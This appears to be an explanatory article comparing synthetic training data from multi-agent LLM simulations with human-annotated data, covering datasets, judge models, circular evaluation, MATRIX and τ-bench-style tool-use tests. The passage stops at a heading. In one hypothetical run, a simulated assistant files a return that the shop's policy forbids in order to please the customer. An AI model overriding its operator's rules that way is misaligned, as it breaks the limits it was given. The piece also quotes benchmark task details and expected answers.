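# Training data from multi-agent LLM simulations compared with human-annotated data

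## Human annotation, simulated data and the jobs they do

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. To turn it into an assistant that answers questions or handles a customer's complaint, developers need additional, more specific examples. When people write the questions, write the answers or judge existing answers, the result is human-annotated data. Examples written by a model are called synthetic data. In a multi-agent simulation, several instances of a model play different roles, such as a customer and a shop assistant, and react to one another, and the record of their interaction becomes data. The model that produces the data is called the generator, and the model that learns from it is called the student. How well synthetic data can replace human-annotated data depends heavily on what it is used for.

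### Training, testing and grading

Training starts with pretraining. The model reads up to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers adjust its parameters Θ to raise the sum

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where each term is the log-probability that the model gives to the actual token uᵢ after the k tokens before it. This makes a good continuer of text and a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A Llama 3.1 model fresh from pretraining names George W. Bush, then wanders off to the governor of Florida and a deadline in gambling law. Tülu 3, a model with later training, names Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops.

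That later training uses several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce finished answers to prompts, token by token. Preference tuning uses pairs of whole answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

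In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to do what earned it. The reward can come from a reward model, as above, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct.

All of this uses training data, which change the model. Test data only measure it, and the measurement is valid only if the model has not seen them before. Developers therefore keep a held-out test set, whose examples they exclude from training and from the prompts they give to the generator. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a generator may have memorised public test questions during its own pretraining and may paraphrase them when asked for new training examples, so that the test leaks into training without anyone copying it. Grading is a separate job, in which a person or an automated system judges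 the model's answers to the test questions. Errors also do more harm in test data than in training data. A few wrong labels among many thousands of training examples may do little harm, but a wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of every model that gets the question right.

### Three meanings of "human data"

When a developer calls a dataset human, they may mean that people wrote the questions or requests. They may also mean that people wrote the answers, or provided labels by judging them. Or they may mean that the dataset records what people actually did in a conversation, including what they asked next and which detail they forgot to mention. Few well-known datasets are human in all three senses.

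*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) pairs prompts written by people with replies written by models. The team offered the public free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, on condition that users agreed to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 this produced 1,039,785 public conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, in 68 languages. About 41% of the conversations run to more than one turn, so the dataset also records how people follow up. Because every reply came from a model, a student model that learns to imitate those replies is learning from synthetic data. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WildChat-50M*, added replies from more than 50 openly available models to the same human prompts.

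*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. Seventeen models wrote the replies, and paid annotators said which of two replies was better. The *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, or ABCD (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), contains 10,042 customer-service chats in which people wrote both sides.

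| Dataset | Who wrote the inputs | Who wrote the replies | Who labelled or judged | Recorded human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | a model | a model | nobody | none |
| WildChat | real users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models | nobody | users talking to a chatbot |
| UltraFeedback | people and models | models | GPT-4 | little |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | real users | 17 models | people | partial |
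| ABCD | paid workers playing customers | paid workers playing agents | a program, from the assigned scenario | two people talking |

HelpSteer3-Preference is labelled "partial" because Wang and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's earlier turns with turns from other models, to keep ChatGPT's text out of their data. A user's second message therefore responds to a reply that no longer appears in the dataset. This hardly matters for judging the final answer, but it would matter a good deal for studying how people react to assistants.

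Raw logs of real use may contain a fair amount of scripted traffic. WildChat-4.8M, the later and larger release, shows huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses towards the end of the period it covers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational traffic.

### How people annotate, and what it costs

An annotation project normally begins with written guidelines on what counts as a good answer and how to treat awkward cases. Several people then label each example independently, and the organisers measure how closely the labels agree. Many projects resolve disagreements through adjudication, in which an experienced annotator reads the disputed example and decides the label.

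HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The specialist portions required a relevant degree, work experience in software or fluency in the language. Three to five people judged each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified their judgment in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to one another and did not adjudicate disagreements. If those three differed by more than two points, they discarded the example; otherwise, they averaged the three.

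After filtering, the judgments agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises a disagreement between −3 and +3 far more than one between −1 and +1. Because the kappa covers only judgments that passed the filter, it is weak evidence of how often people disagreed before filtering. The labels may also depend on which company managed the annotators. Annotators hired through one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those hired through another mostly gave scores close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies' training caused this difference, though easier prompts could also explain it.

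The price of annotation varies widely with the task. According to Lambert, a human preference judgment costs at least a dollar as of 2026, and sometimes more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Simple labels are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label for hate speech in TikTok comments cost about 8.3 cents from a human and about a tenth of a cent from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap can be much smaller with an expensive model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that an example labelled by three crowdworkers cost £0.41, and estimates that the same example would cost $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most a quarter of a cent with a locally run model.

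The cost of human annotation depends on whether one counts all examples, only usable ones or only correct ones. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only some workers' answers. This raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, more than the $68.75 they paid local students. Per correct example, the crowdworkers were again cheaper than the students.

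### Why developers simulate

The obvious reasons to replace human annotators with models are money and time. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI in 2024. One practitioner, who worked on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), said security experts spent up to 45 minutes on a single sample. Others had to score thousands of outputs every week, which no team of human reviewers could manage.

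Interviewees also raised privacy. One interviewee's company had to delete real customers' feedback after 30 days but had no such duty for a synthetic version, though the interviewees called the legal position a grey area. Synthetic data can also cover rare cases. A shop may wait months for a customer who wants to return half of a gift that somebody else bought with an expired card, but a developer can ask a model for five hundred such examples right away. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) give another reason to use synthetic data, which is that new, high-quality human text is increasingly scarce.

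Assistants that use tools, such as a program that looks up an order, pose a more basic problem because training them requires trajectories, which are full records of a task with its messages, tool calls and results. WildChat contains only chat messages. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) cites the scarcity of good trajectory datasets as its reason for generating them. Companies that run such assistants presumably hold plenty of real trajectories, but the privacy rules that trouble Kapania's interviewees give these companies good reason not to share them.

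Synthetic data has displaced people more in some tasks than in others. According to Lambert, synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. The picture is mixed for preference data, and leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. People are still needed for benchmarks and their correct answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Asking more people helps with noise, because individual errors go in different directions, but asking the same model repeatedly will not reveal bias, because its errors go in the same direction.

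### One return, recorded twice

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket because it is too small, but the shop's return period ended last week.

A human-written record of this could look like the chats in ABCD. A worker playing the customer receives a short description of the problem and a picture of the product, with no instructions on how to solve it. Another worker plays the agent, after passing a 20-question quiz on the shop's rules that only about a fifth of candidates passed. The customer types several messages in a row, misspells a word and corrects it on the next line with an asterisk. The agent asks for a name, pulls up the account, checks the purchase and explains that the rules do not allow a refund. The average chat has 22 turns. Chen and colleagues recorded people acting out purchases they had not made, and a worker on an hourly budget may give up on a refund sooner than a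 shopper who has lost eighty dollars.

In the simulated record, one model instance, the user simulator, receives a persona, which is a description of a person to play, such as an impatient retired teacher who wants a refund. A second instance plays the assistant and can call tools that look up orders and issue refunds. They exchange messages until the request is resolved, and a checker may discard conversations that went wrong. The developer repeats the process ten thousand times with other personas and products.

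Diversity is how much those ten thousand conversations differ from one another, and the word means little without a stated measure. One of Kapania's interviewees counted how many of a thousand generated examples were redundant. The jacket conversations could score well on that test because they contain ten thousand different names and order numbers, even if every customer gives the order number in the first message and accepts the first refusal. Another interviewee saw a more obvious failure after asking a model for prompts about social and cultural identity: "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example in the instructions mentioned Mexican food.

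Grounding ties simulated data to something outside the model. If the jacket order is in a real database and the refund tool changes an entry there, a program can check afterwards whether the assistant broke the rule on late returns. If the model invents the order, the rule and the result of the refund, there is no outside record to check them against. A document or a set of recorded human conversations can also provide grounding, but each source constrains a different part of the simulation. A database, for example, fixes the details of the order but not how patient the simulated customer is.

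Circular evaluation means testing a model with questions, simulated users or judgments that come from the model that made its training data, or from a similar one. For example, the model that generated the ten thousand returns might also play the customer in the test and grade the assistant. If it never generates a customer who lies about the purchase date, both the training data and the test will lack that customer, and the grade will be high. Kapania and colleagues call this practice "chaining", and their interviewees described doing it.

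Many of the methods for simulating data are now common. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools over several turns, a language model plays the customer, GPT-4o-mini writes the opening requests and the information that the customer holds back, and other models score the result. Using models in these roles does not by itself make the benchmark circular, but it would become circular if used to test an assistant trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o-mini or a closely related model.

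### Answer keys and judge models

Some benchmarks have an answer key. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check a model's answers against the key and report the percentage correct. A task such as "write a polite refusal to this customer" has no answer key, so developers use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, usually under written instructions much like those for human annotators.

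MT-bench has GPT-4 score each reply. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from users of a public website for comparing chatbots, but its scores still measure the judge model's preferences.

WildChat is an early example of how easily one model can both supply training data and judge the result. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on WildChat conversations and tested it on MT-bench, where it averaged 6.35 against 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies used for training, and GPT-4 also judged the test. The 0.09-point lead may be genuine, but judge models tend to favour answers that resemble their own, and this test could not distinguish a real improvement from that bias.

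An answer key protects against this only if it comes from a different source. RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, has a key, but Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 chose the "correct" reply for some of the harder chat prompts, which biases the test towards reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

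## Simulating a society of agents to write instructions

Supervised fine-tuning needs thousands of instructions (requests like those users type), each paired with an answer. A model can write both, but it writes similar instructions when given the same prompt repeatedly, so the prompt has to change each time. One elaborate way to do this is to simulate a small society and write instructions based on what happens to its members.

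### Role-play and personas

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) was an early version with only two agents. One instance of GPT-3.5 played a user, such as a stock trader, and another played an assistant, such as a Python programmer. A further prompt turned a vague idea ("develop a trading bot") into a specific task. The user then gave one instruction at a time and the assistant replied with a solution, until the user declared the task done or the conversation reached 40 messages. The model also generated the roles and tasks. Fifty user roles, fifty assistant roles and ten tasks for each pairing gave 25,000 conversations.

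Some of these conversations failed in ways that human conversations rarely do. The assistant would start giving orders and the user would obey, or the two would keep thanking each other and saying goodbye. Li and colleagues wrote rules against this into the prompts and ended any conversation in which the assistant began giving instructions. They then trained a small LLaMA model on these conversations and three related datasets. It solved 14.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval at the first attempt, up from 10.5% before this training. Human raters also preferred the two agents' solutions to single answers from GPT-3.5, by 76% to 10%. However, GPT-4 had condensed each conversation into the solution that the raters saw, so part of that margin may be due to GPT-4.

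In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) relied on a large number of personas rather than conversations between them. They showed a model pages from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write or like each one. To include people who leave few traces online, such as a child or a beggar, they asked the model who was close to each persona and repeated the question six times. After they removed near-duplicates, the collection, called Persona Hub, held 1,015,863,523 personas. A developer can add one to a request such as "create a math problem" to get a problem that suits the persona. When the persona is a linguist, for example, the model writes a question about spacing eight people around a conference table.

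GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million mathematics problems in this way and GPT-4o solved them. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark after training on 1.07 million of them, compared with 49.6% for the chat version released by Qwen2's developers. MATH has reference answers, so the gain does not depend on a judge model's ratings. But Ge and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a million problems written without personas and solved by GPT-4o, which might also have raised the score a good deal. Better evidence for personas comes from *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), in which a model writes instructions from web pages. Leaving out the persona of the page's author lowered scores on almost every benchmark.

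### How MATRIX runs its society

Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined many personas with interaction between them in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*. They reasoned that people ask for help because something has happened to them, as when a flight is delayed and passengers need another route. Their simulator, MATRIX, produces such situations, and a second component, MATRIX-Gen, turns them into instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, runs the whole simulation and writes the instructions.

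Each agent is based on the tweets of a real X user. The model proposed 500 topic tags from 175 seed instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers then searched X for the top three users under each tag and kept 1,000 profiles. The model removed identifying details and rewrote each person's tweets as plain statements, which became that agent's memory. The agents therefore reflect recorded human behaviour, but only that of people who rank highly for a topic on X. Tang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on seed instructions, but their own selection of users also depended on seed instructions.

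Next, the model gives each agent a life goal and a plan. One agent, a hospital matron, wants to create a place where patients and staff thrive, and the first of the eight steps in her plan is to gather their feedback. When an agent hears of something relevant, it reacts based on its memory and personality. Otherwise, it continues with its plan.

If all 1,000 agents received every message, they would get too many irrelevant ones. Tang and colleagues therefore convert each agent's profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the embeddings to sort the agents into 200 groups with similar profiles. They chose 200 because of hardware limits. The groups have between one and ten members, so some agents are alone in theirs.

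The language model also serves as each group's modulator. Given an action and a list of profiles, the modulator selects the people who could reasonably know about the action. It also compares the action with the other groups' past scenarios to decide whether to pass it on to those groups. Once every agent in the group has acted, the record of their actions becomes a scenario. The groups then exchange news, and the next scenario begins.

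The agents often "interact" without conversing. In one printed example, an esports coach, a pharmacist and a software engineer never address one another. In the first scenario, the coach streams a video game, the pharmacist studies patient-satisfaction data and the engineer surveys artists. By the third, the pharmacist plays the coach's game and finds its teamwork inspiring for healthcare, while the coach asks healthcare providers for feedback on their communication skills. The agents have clearly influenced one another, but it is hard to say that this made them more lifelike.

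MATRIX-Gen then retrieves scenarios that suit the developer's purpose, such as coding or safety. It puts an agent's persona and action into a prompt to generate the instruction that this person would write. In one scenario, a tech-savvy IT manager who wants to learn data science is taking a Python course and analysing data about cars. The resulting instruction is a question about how to adjust two settings of a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict fuel economy better from engine size and weight. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also writes the answer.

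The student model trains only on the question and answer, not on the simulation that produced them. The IT manager's scenario also involves no other people, so a persona and a one-line situation might have produced the same question.

### Results with 10,000 examples

Tang and colleagues trained the same base models on 10,000 examples from each of eight datasets to compare the datasets fairly. The table shows WildChat, Magpie and MATRIX-Gen. Magpie is synthetic data from a single model, which receives an empty chat template and writes the user's message itself.

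| Student and training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 5.6 | 9.6 | 43.1 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Magpie | 11.2 | 12.6 | 61.2 | 30.7 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATRIX-Gen | 14.7 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 35.5 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WildChat | 19.9 | 13.1 | 69.3 | 29.2 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Magpie | 22.5 | 14.8 | 67.0 | 31.4 | 43.6 | 71.3 |
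| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATRIX-Gen | 43.2 | 25.9 | 71.9 | 32.5 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

Only Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 depend on a judge model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions, and HumanEval runs the code a model writes.

On Llama-3-8B, MATRIX-Gen's clearest lead over both rival datasets is on the judge-scored tests. Its Arena-Hard score is more than two and a half times WildChat's. On IFEval, MATH and HumanEval, the two are within about one point of each other, with WildChat ahead on IFEval and MATH. WildChat trails by almost 17 points on MMLU, but that gap shrinks to less than three on Qwen, so its low score may have more to do with how the Llama student formatted its answers than with gaps in its knowledge. Something similar probably happened with ShareGPT, whose Llama student solved 0.6% of HumanEval while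 its Qwen student solved 74.4%.

The Qwen results are stronger evidence for MATRIX-Gen because the lead extends to tests scored without a judge model. It beats WildChat by ten points on MATH and by 5.5 on HumanEval, or nine of the 164 problems. Without a score for Qwen before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of this lead comes from learning. Qwen scores around 40% on MATH after training on Magpie or Tulu 3, another popular dataset, so some of these datasets may have damaged abilities that Qwen already had, and MATRIX-Gen may just have done less damage.

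These experiments compare real users' questions answered by GPT with simulated users' questions answered by Llama. They don't compare human answers with synthetic ones, because WildChat's replies are also written by a model. Either the questions or the answering model could explain the result. The gains are larger on Qwen, so it can't be the only reason that Llama's answers are easier for a Llama student to imitate. A cleaner test would have Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer WildChat's prompts too, much as Feuer and Hegde did with other open models.

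Tang and colleagues next trained the student on 10,000 preference pairs, each ranking Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer above the student's own. The resulting Llama-3-8B student scored 22.7 on Arena-Hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had generated the data and which Meta had trained on more than ten million examples, scored 20.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the student's win rate was 31.3% against 22.6%, but correcting for answer length narrowed this to 24.2% against 22.9%, so most of the lead seems to come from longer answers. The same student trained on UltraFeedback's preference data instead scored only 14.0 on Arena-Hard. However, MATRIX-Gen's pairs, unlike UltraFeedback's, were built around this student's own mistakes, and that alone could give MATRIX-Gen an advantage.

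The researchers also searched for overlap between their data and the tests, and concluded that there was none. Their closest matches weaken that conclusion for the separate coding dataset. One of its examples is to find the longest palindrome that can be picked out of a string, which is also a problem in MBPP, a common programming test. The generator may not have copied this textbook exercise from MBPP, but a student model trained on the example has still seen a test problem during training.

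### What the interaction adds

Two experiments vary the simulation. In the first, Tang and colleagues changed the number of agents and scenarios, and scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose with both, up to 1,000 agents and 10,000 scenarios. This is weak evidence that interaction between agents improves the data, because a larger society also has more personas and more situations to write about. The scores might have risen just as much without any interaction.

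The second experiment tests interaction directly by comparing instructions from a society without communication, one with random communication, and one with groups of similar agents. It measures diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the examples, and realism as a rating from 1 to 5.

| Communication | Diversity | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6085 | 3.04 |
| Random | 0.6210 | 3.09 |
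| Between similar agents | 0.6664 | 3.27 |

Communication seems to help, at least by these measures. Random communication brings only about a fifth of the total gain, so which agents hear each other matters much more than whether they communicate at all. But the realism ratings come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the instructions, and a rise of 0.23 on a five-point scale is small. The comparison also covers only the data, with no test scores for student models trained on each of the three versions. Those scores would be needed to judge whether the conversations are worth their cost, which Tang and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

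A preliminary experiment in the same paper suggests that realistic instructions could explain much of the gain, even without a simulation. The researchers had a larger Llama model sort Magpie's instructions into those that a person might really ask in some concrete situation and those that nobody would. They then trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of each. Training on the realistic instructions gave scores of 14.1 on Arena-Hard and 60.4 on MMLU, compared with 10.2 and 57.2 for the others. Training on MATRIX-Gen gave 14.7 and 59.9. Filtering single-model data for realism therefore came within a point of the full simulation on both tests, without using any agents.

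Persona Hub, which has personas but no interaction, is another point of comparison. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each set of questions, with answers written by the same model. The version trained on MATRIX-Gen scored higher on a 500-problem version of MATH (71.4 to 69.6) and on GSM8K (88.7 to 87.3), and the two tied on AIME. It also led by 25 points on HumanEval, but MATRIX-Gen's data included coding questions and Persona Hub's were all mathematics. The small margins in mathematics may underrate MATRIX-Gen, because GPT-4 wrote Persona Hub's problems and a much weaker model wrote MATRIX-Gen's. On the other hand, MATRIX-Gen's set had been filtered by the length of the reasoning. With so many differences, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of interaction.

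There is good evidence that MATRIX-Gen is a good dataset for its size, but much weaker evidence that simulating a society of agents made it good.

### Later simulated societies

Later projects mostly replaced the open-ended society with fewer agents and a specific purpose. In *MASTER* (Yue, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents of differing cognitive levels act out three kinds of teaching scene. The agents enrich existing training data, so they do not have to invent their subject matter.

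*SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates parents talking to their children about sexual health, where privacy makes real recordings scarce. GPT-4o mini wrote 425 of the opening situations, and 74 came from parents' posts on Reddit and StackExchange. One agent plays the parent and follows published guidelines, another plays the child, and a moderator ends the conversation. At each turn the program draws the child's engagement from a normal distribution, whose mean shifts with how well the child received the parent's last remark. Some of the variation in the child's mood is therefore random and does not depend on the language model, which tends to be agreeable.

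The project produced 1,495 dialogues. They were less diverse than dialogues that a single model wrote in one go, as measured by the distance between embeddings (0.30 against 0.41). But Tabarsi and colleagues say the single model's dialogues followed almost the same pattern each time, and a judge model rated the project's dialogues as more varied.

Role-playing systems are a rare case where simulated data can be added separately. *AdaMARP* (2026) first trained a Qwen model on role-play extracted from existing material, which raised its score from 8.37 to 8.49. Adding synthesised role-play, in which the scene and cast change, raised it to 8.72. GPT-5-Chat did the scoring, and the second training set was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation either.

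Other projects focus less on variety than on consistency between records. In a simulated company, one incident should appear in a chat thread, a support ticket, a report and an invoice, but language models without outside constraints will contradict one another across these records. *OrgForge* (2026) argues that training can reinforce such errors and that something outside the model must enforce consistency. MATRIX did not need this because each of its instructions stands alone. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) sets a similar standard for simulations of social life, which should produce not only believable agents but also data that people can audit and that improve the deployed model.

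Human annotations can also improve the simulator itself. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected 57,000 human annotations of the steps that simulated agents take before acting, such as planning or retrieving a memory. Training open models on these annotations made the simulations more faithful and the agents better at coordinating. MATRIX, by contrast, used people only as a source for its profiles.

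Two similarly named projects increase scale in different ways. *Matrix*, a framework from a different team than MATRIX, replaces the central program that usually coordinates the agents with distributed message queues, so that larger simulations do not stall. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion personas for testing products on a simulated population, but it deliberately leaves out lasting social worlds where the personas would meet, which makes it closer to Persona Hub than to MATRIX.

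*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model built to run on a user's own device and the simulated societies used to train it as an assistant. Each simulated world centres on one persona with 10 to 14 contacts and includes weeks of correspondence, calendar events and documents. The assistant works through tools that take the same inputs and return output in the same format as the real ones. A filter then removes duplicates, conversations in which a character steps out of the fiction, and any trajectory in which the assistant failed to complete its task.

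## Simulating a user, an assistant and its tools

Most simulated data for tool-using assistants requires only a user simulator, an assistant with tools and a checker, far fewer components than a simulated society. Only the user simulator is given the whole goal, so the assistant has to ask for details. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the outcome with the correct one and keeps or rejects the trajectory.

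The tools may be ordinary programs that act on a database, or another model may generate their replies. The checker may be a program that compares database entries, a judge model that reads the transcript, or both. These two choices largely determine which mistakes remain in the training data.

### Two attempts at one return

The customer whose jacket is too small and whose return period ended last week might also have bought a belt two weeks after the jacket, which the shop would still take back. The user simulator is instructed to ask for a refund on both, to give the order numbers only if the assistant asks, and to object once before accepting a refusal. The developer also stores the correct result, in which the belt's order has the status "return requested" and the jacket's order is unchanged. If the customer had asked to return only the jacket, an assistant that did nothing would leave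 the database in the correct state and pass.

In the first run, the assistant asks for the order numbers, looks up both orders and explains that it is too late to return the jacket. The customer objects. The assistant repeats the rule, asks whether to go ahead with the belt return and files it. A program finds that the database has exactly one change and that it is correct, so it keeps the trajectory.

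In the second run, the customer objects in the same words, the assistant apologises and files both returns, and the customer thanks it warmly. The program rejects this trajectory because the database now contains a return that the rules forbid, even though the conversation may well be more pleasant to read than the first.

The developer can then fine-tune a student model on the assistant's turns in the conversations that passed. In reinforcement learning, the same check supplies the reward, and failed runs are also useful as examples that get no reward.

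### τ-bench, the same loop as a test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop to test assistants. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, GPT-4 plays the customer and follows a written instruction that only it sees. The assistant gets a policy document and a set of tools, and it can reach the database only through those tools. The customer cannot see how the assistant uses the tools.

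In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If only one is possible, Davis's instruction is to choose whichever saves more money, but also to find out how much each would save. The assistant passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". Each check scores 0 or 1 and the two scores are multiplied, so the assistant gets no credit for passing only one.

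In τ-bench, people wrote the customers' instructions and determined the correct database changes, while a model generates everything the customer says. The human work was the slow part because each instruction has to lead to only one possible outcome. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time. The researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

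Yao and colleagues also wanted to know how reliably an assistant succeeds. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that it solves the same task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An assistant that succeeds in four of eight trials has a pass^1 of 50% but a pass^2 of only 21%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks at a single attempt and about 25% in all of eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

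τ-bench customers can only talk, which does not suit technical support, where the customer has to do some of the work. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated customer a simulated phone with 30 tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. The assistant has to get the customer to use them. Each small fault comes with a function that creates it, one that repairs it and one that tests whether the repair worked. Combinations of faults gave 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114. Models did about 20 points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could operate the phone themselves.

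The phone also limits what the customer can get wrong, because a program determines what the phone's screen shows. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for this simulated customer, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% for the customer in τ-bench's shop. Such errors add a lot of noise when developers compare models whose scores are a few points apart.

Later tests keep the basic design. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an assistant and executable tools across several service domains. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has 173 tools in ten domains, compared with 28 in two for τ-bench. Its simulated customers also show emotions.

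### Writing the answer before the conversation

Training needs thousands of such tasks, too many to write and check by hand. If a model wrote each conversation in one go, one invented order number early on would spoil everything after it. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a blueprint, which contains the customer's request, the correct tool calls and the information the customer should receive. The system simulates a conversation only after checking the blueprint.

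Researchers at Salesforce used τ-bench's tools and policies. A program picks tools that can follow one another, and a model writes a task around them, with a persona from Persona Hub. The program then executes the proposed calls and automatically tests the result against the shop's rules. Next, several judge models vote on whether the calls do what the customer asked for. If a blueprint (the task and its calls) fails, the model receives a summary of the faults and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of the blueprints passed, compared with 28% without it.

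Long tasks fail these checks more often, so the system also builds them from short tasks that have passed. It joins the tool calls of two or more tasks, rechecks the rules in case the customer now both cancels and returns the same order, and has a model write a single request that covers everything.

In the second phase, a model plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the assistant, with up to three attempts at each task. Only conversations that end in the correct database state and give the customer the right information become training data. About 67% of the simulations succeeded. The average trajectory contains seven tool calls and six customer messages. The researchers released 5,000 trajectories.

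They trained Llama and Qwen models of various sizes on this data, together with older tool-use data.

| Model | τ-bench, shop | τ-bench, airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 50.4 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 43.0 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 71.5 | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| xLAM-2-8B, trained on the data | 58.2 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| xLAM-2-70B, trained on the data | 67.1 | 45.2 | 56.2 |

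The largest student beat GPT-4o, which had played the assistant in its training data, perhaps partly because the filter had removed GPT-4o's failures. But the student had also practised with the same tools and rules that the test uses, and it is not known whether GPT-4o or the Llama and Claude models in the table had done so. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use, is better evidence that the skill transfers. The student scored 75.1% on its multi-turn tasks, compared with at most 47.6% for GPT-4o. Part of that lead may come from the older tool-use data. Prabhakar and colleagues did not test this by training a student without the simulated conversations.

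*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating what makes such conversations useful. A Qwen model wrote 15,096 tool-use tasks, then removed the decisive details from each request. For example, an engineer asks the assistant to look into a checkout service that keeps failing, but only the user simulator is told that a new version just went live. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and tested it on τ²-bench.

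| Training | Airline | Telecom | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B's own | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics and search problems | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| The same, plus tool tasks with nothing hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| The same, plus tool tasks with hidden details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

Tool tasks that spelled everything out were nearly useless for training. Lyu and colleagues explain that a fully specified request leads to nearly identical attempts, and reinforcement learning has little to learn from when no attempt is better than another. However, these tasks also left out the conversation with the user, so the gain from tasks that withheld details could come from the missing details, from practice at talking to a simulated user, or from both. Either way, the evidence for simulating users is much better than any for simulating societies, because the researchers compared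 trained student models.

### When a model also plays the tools

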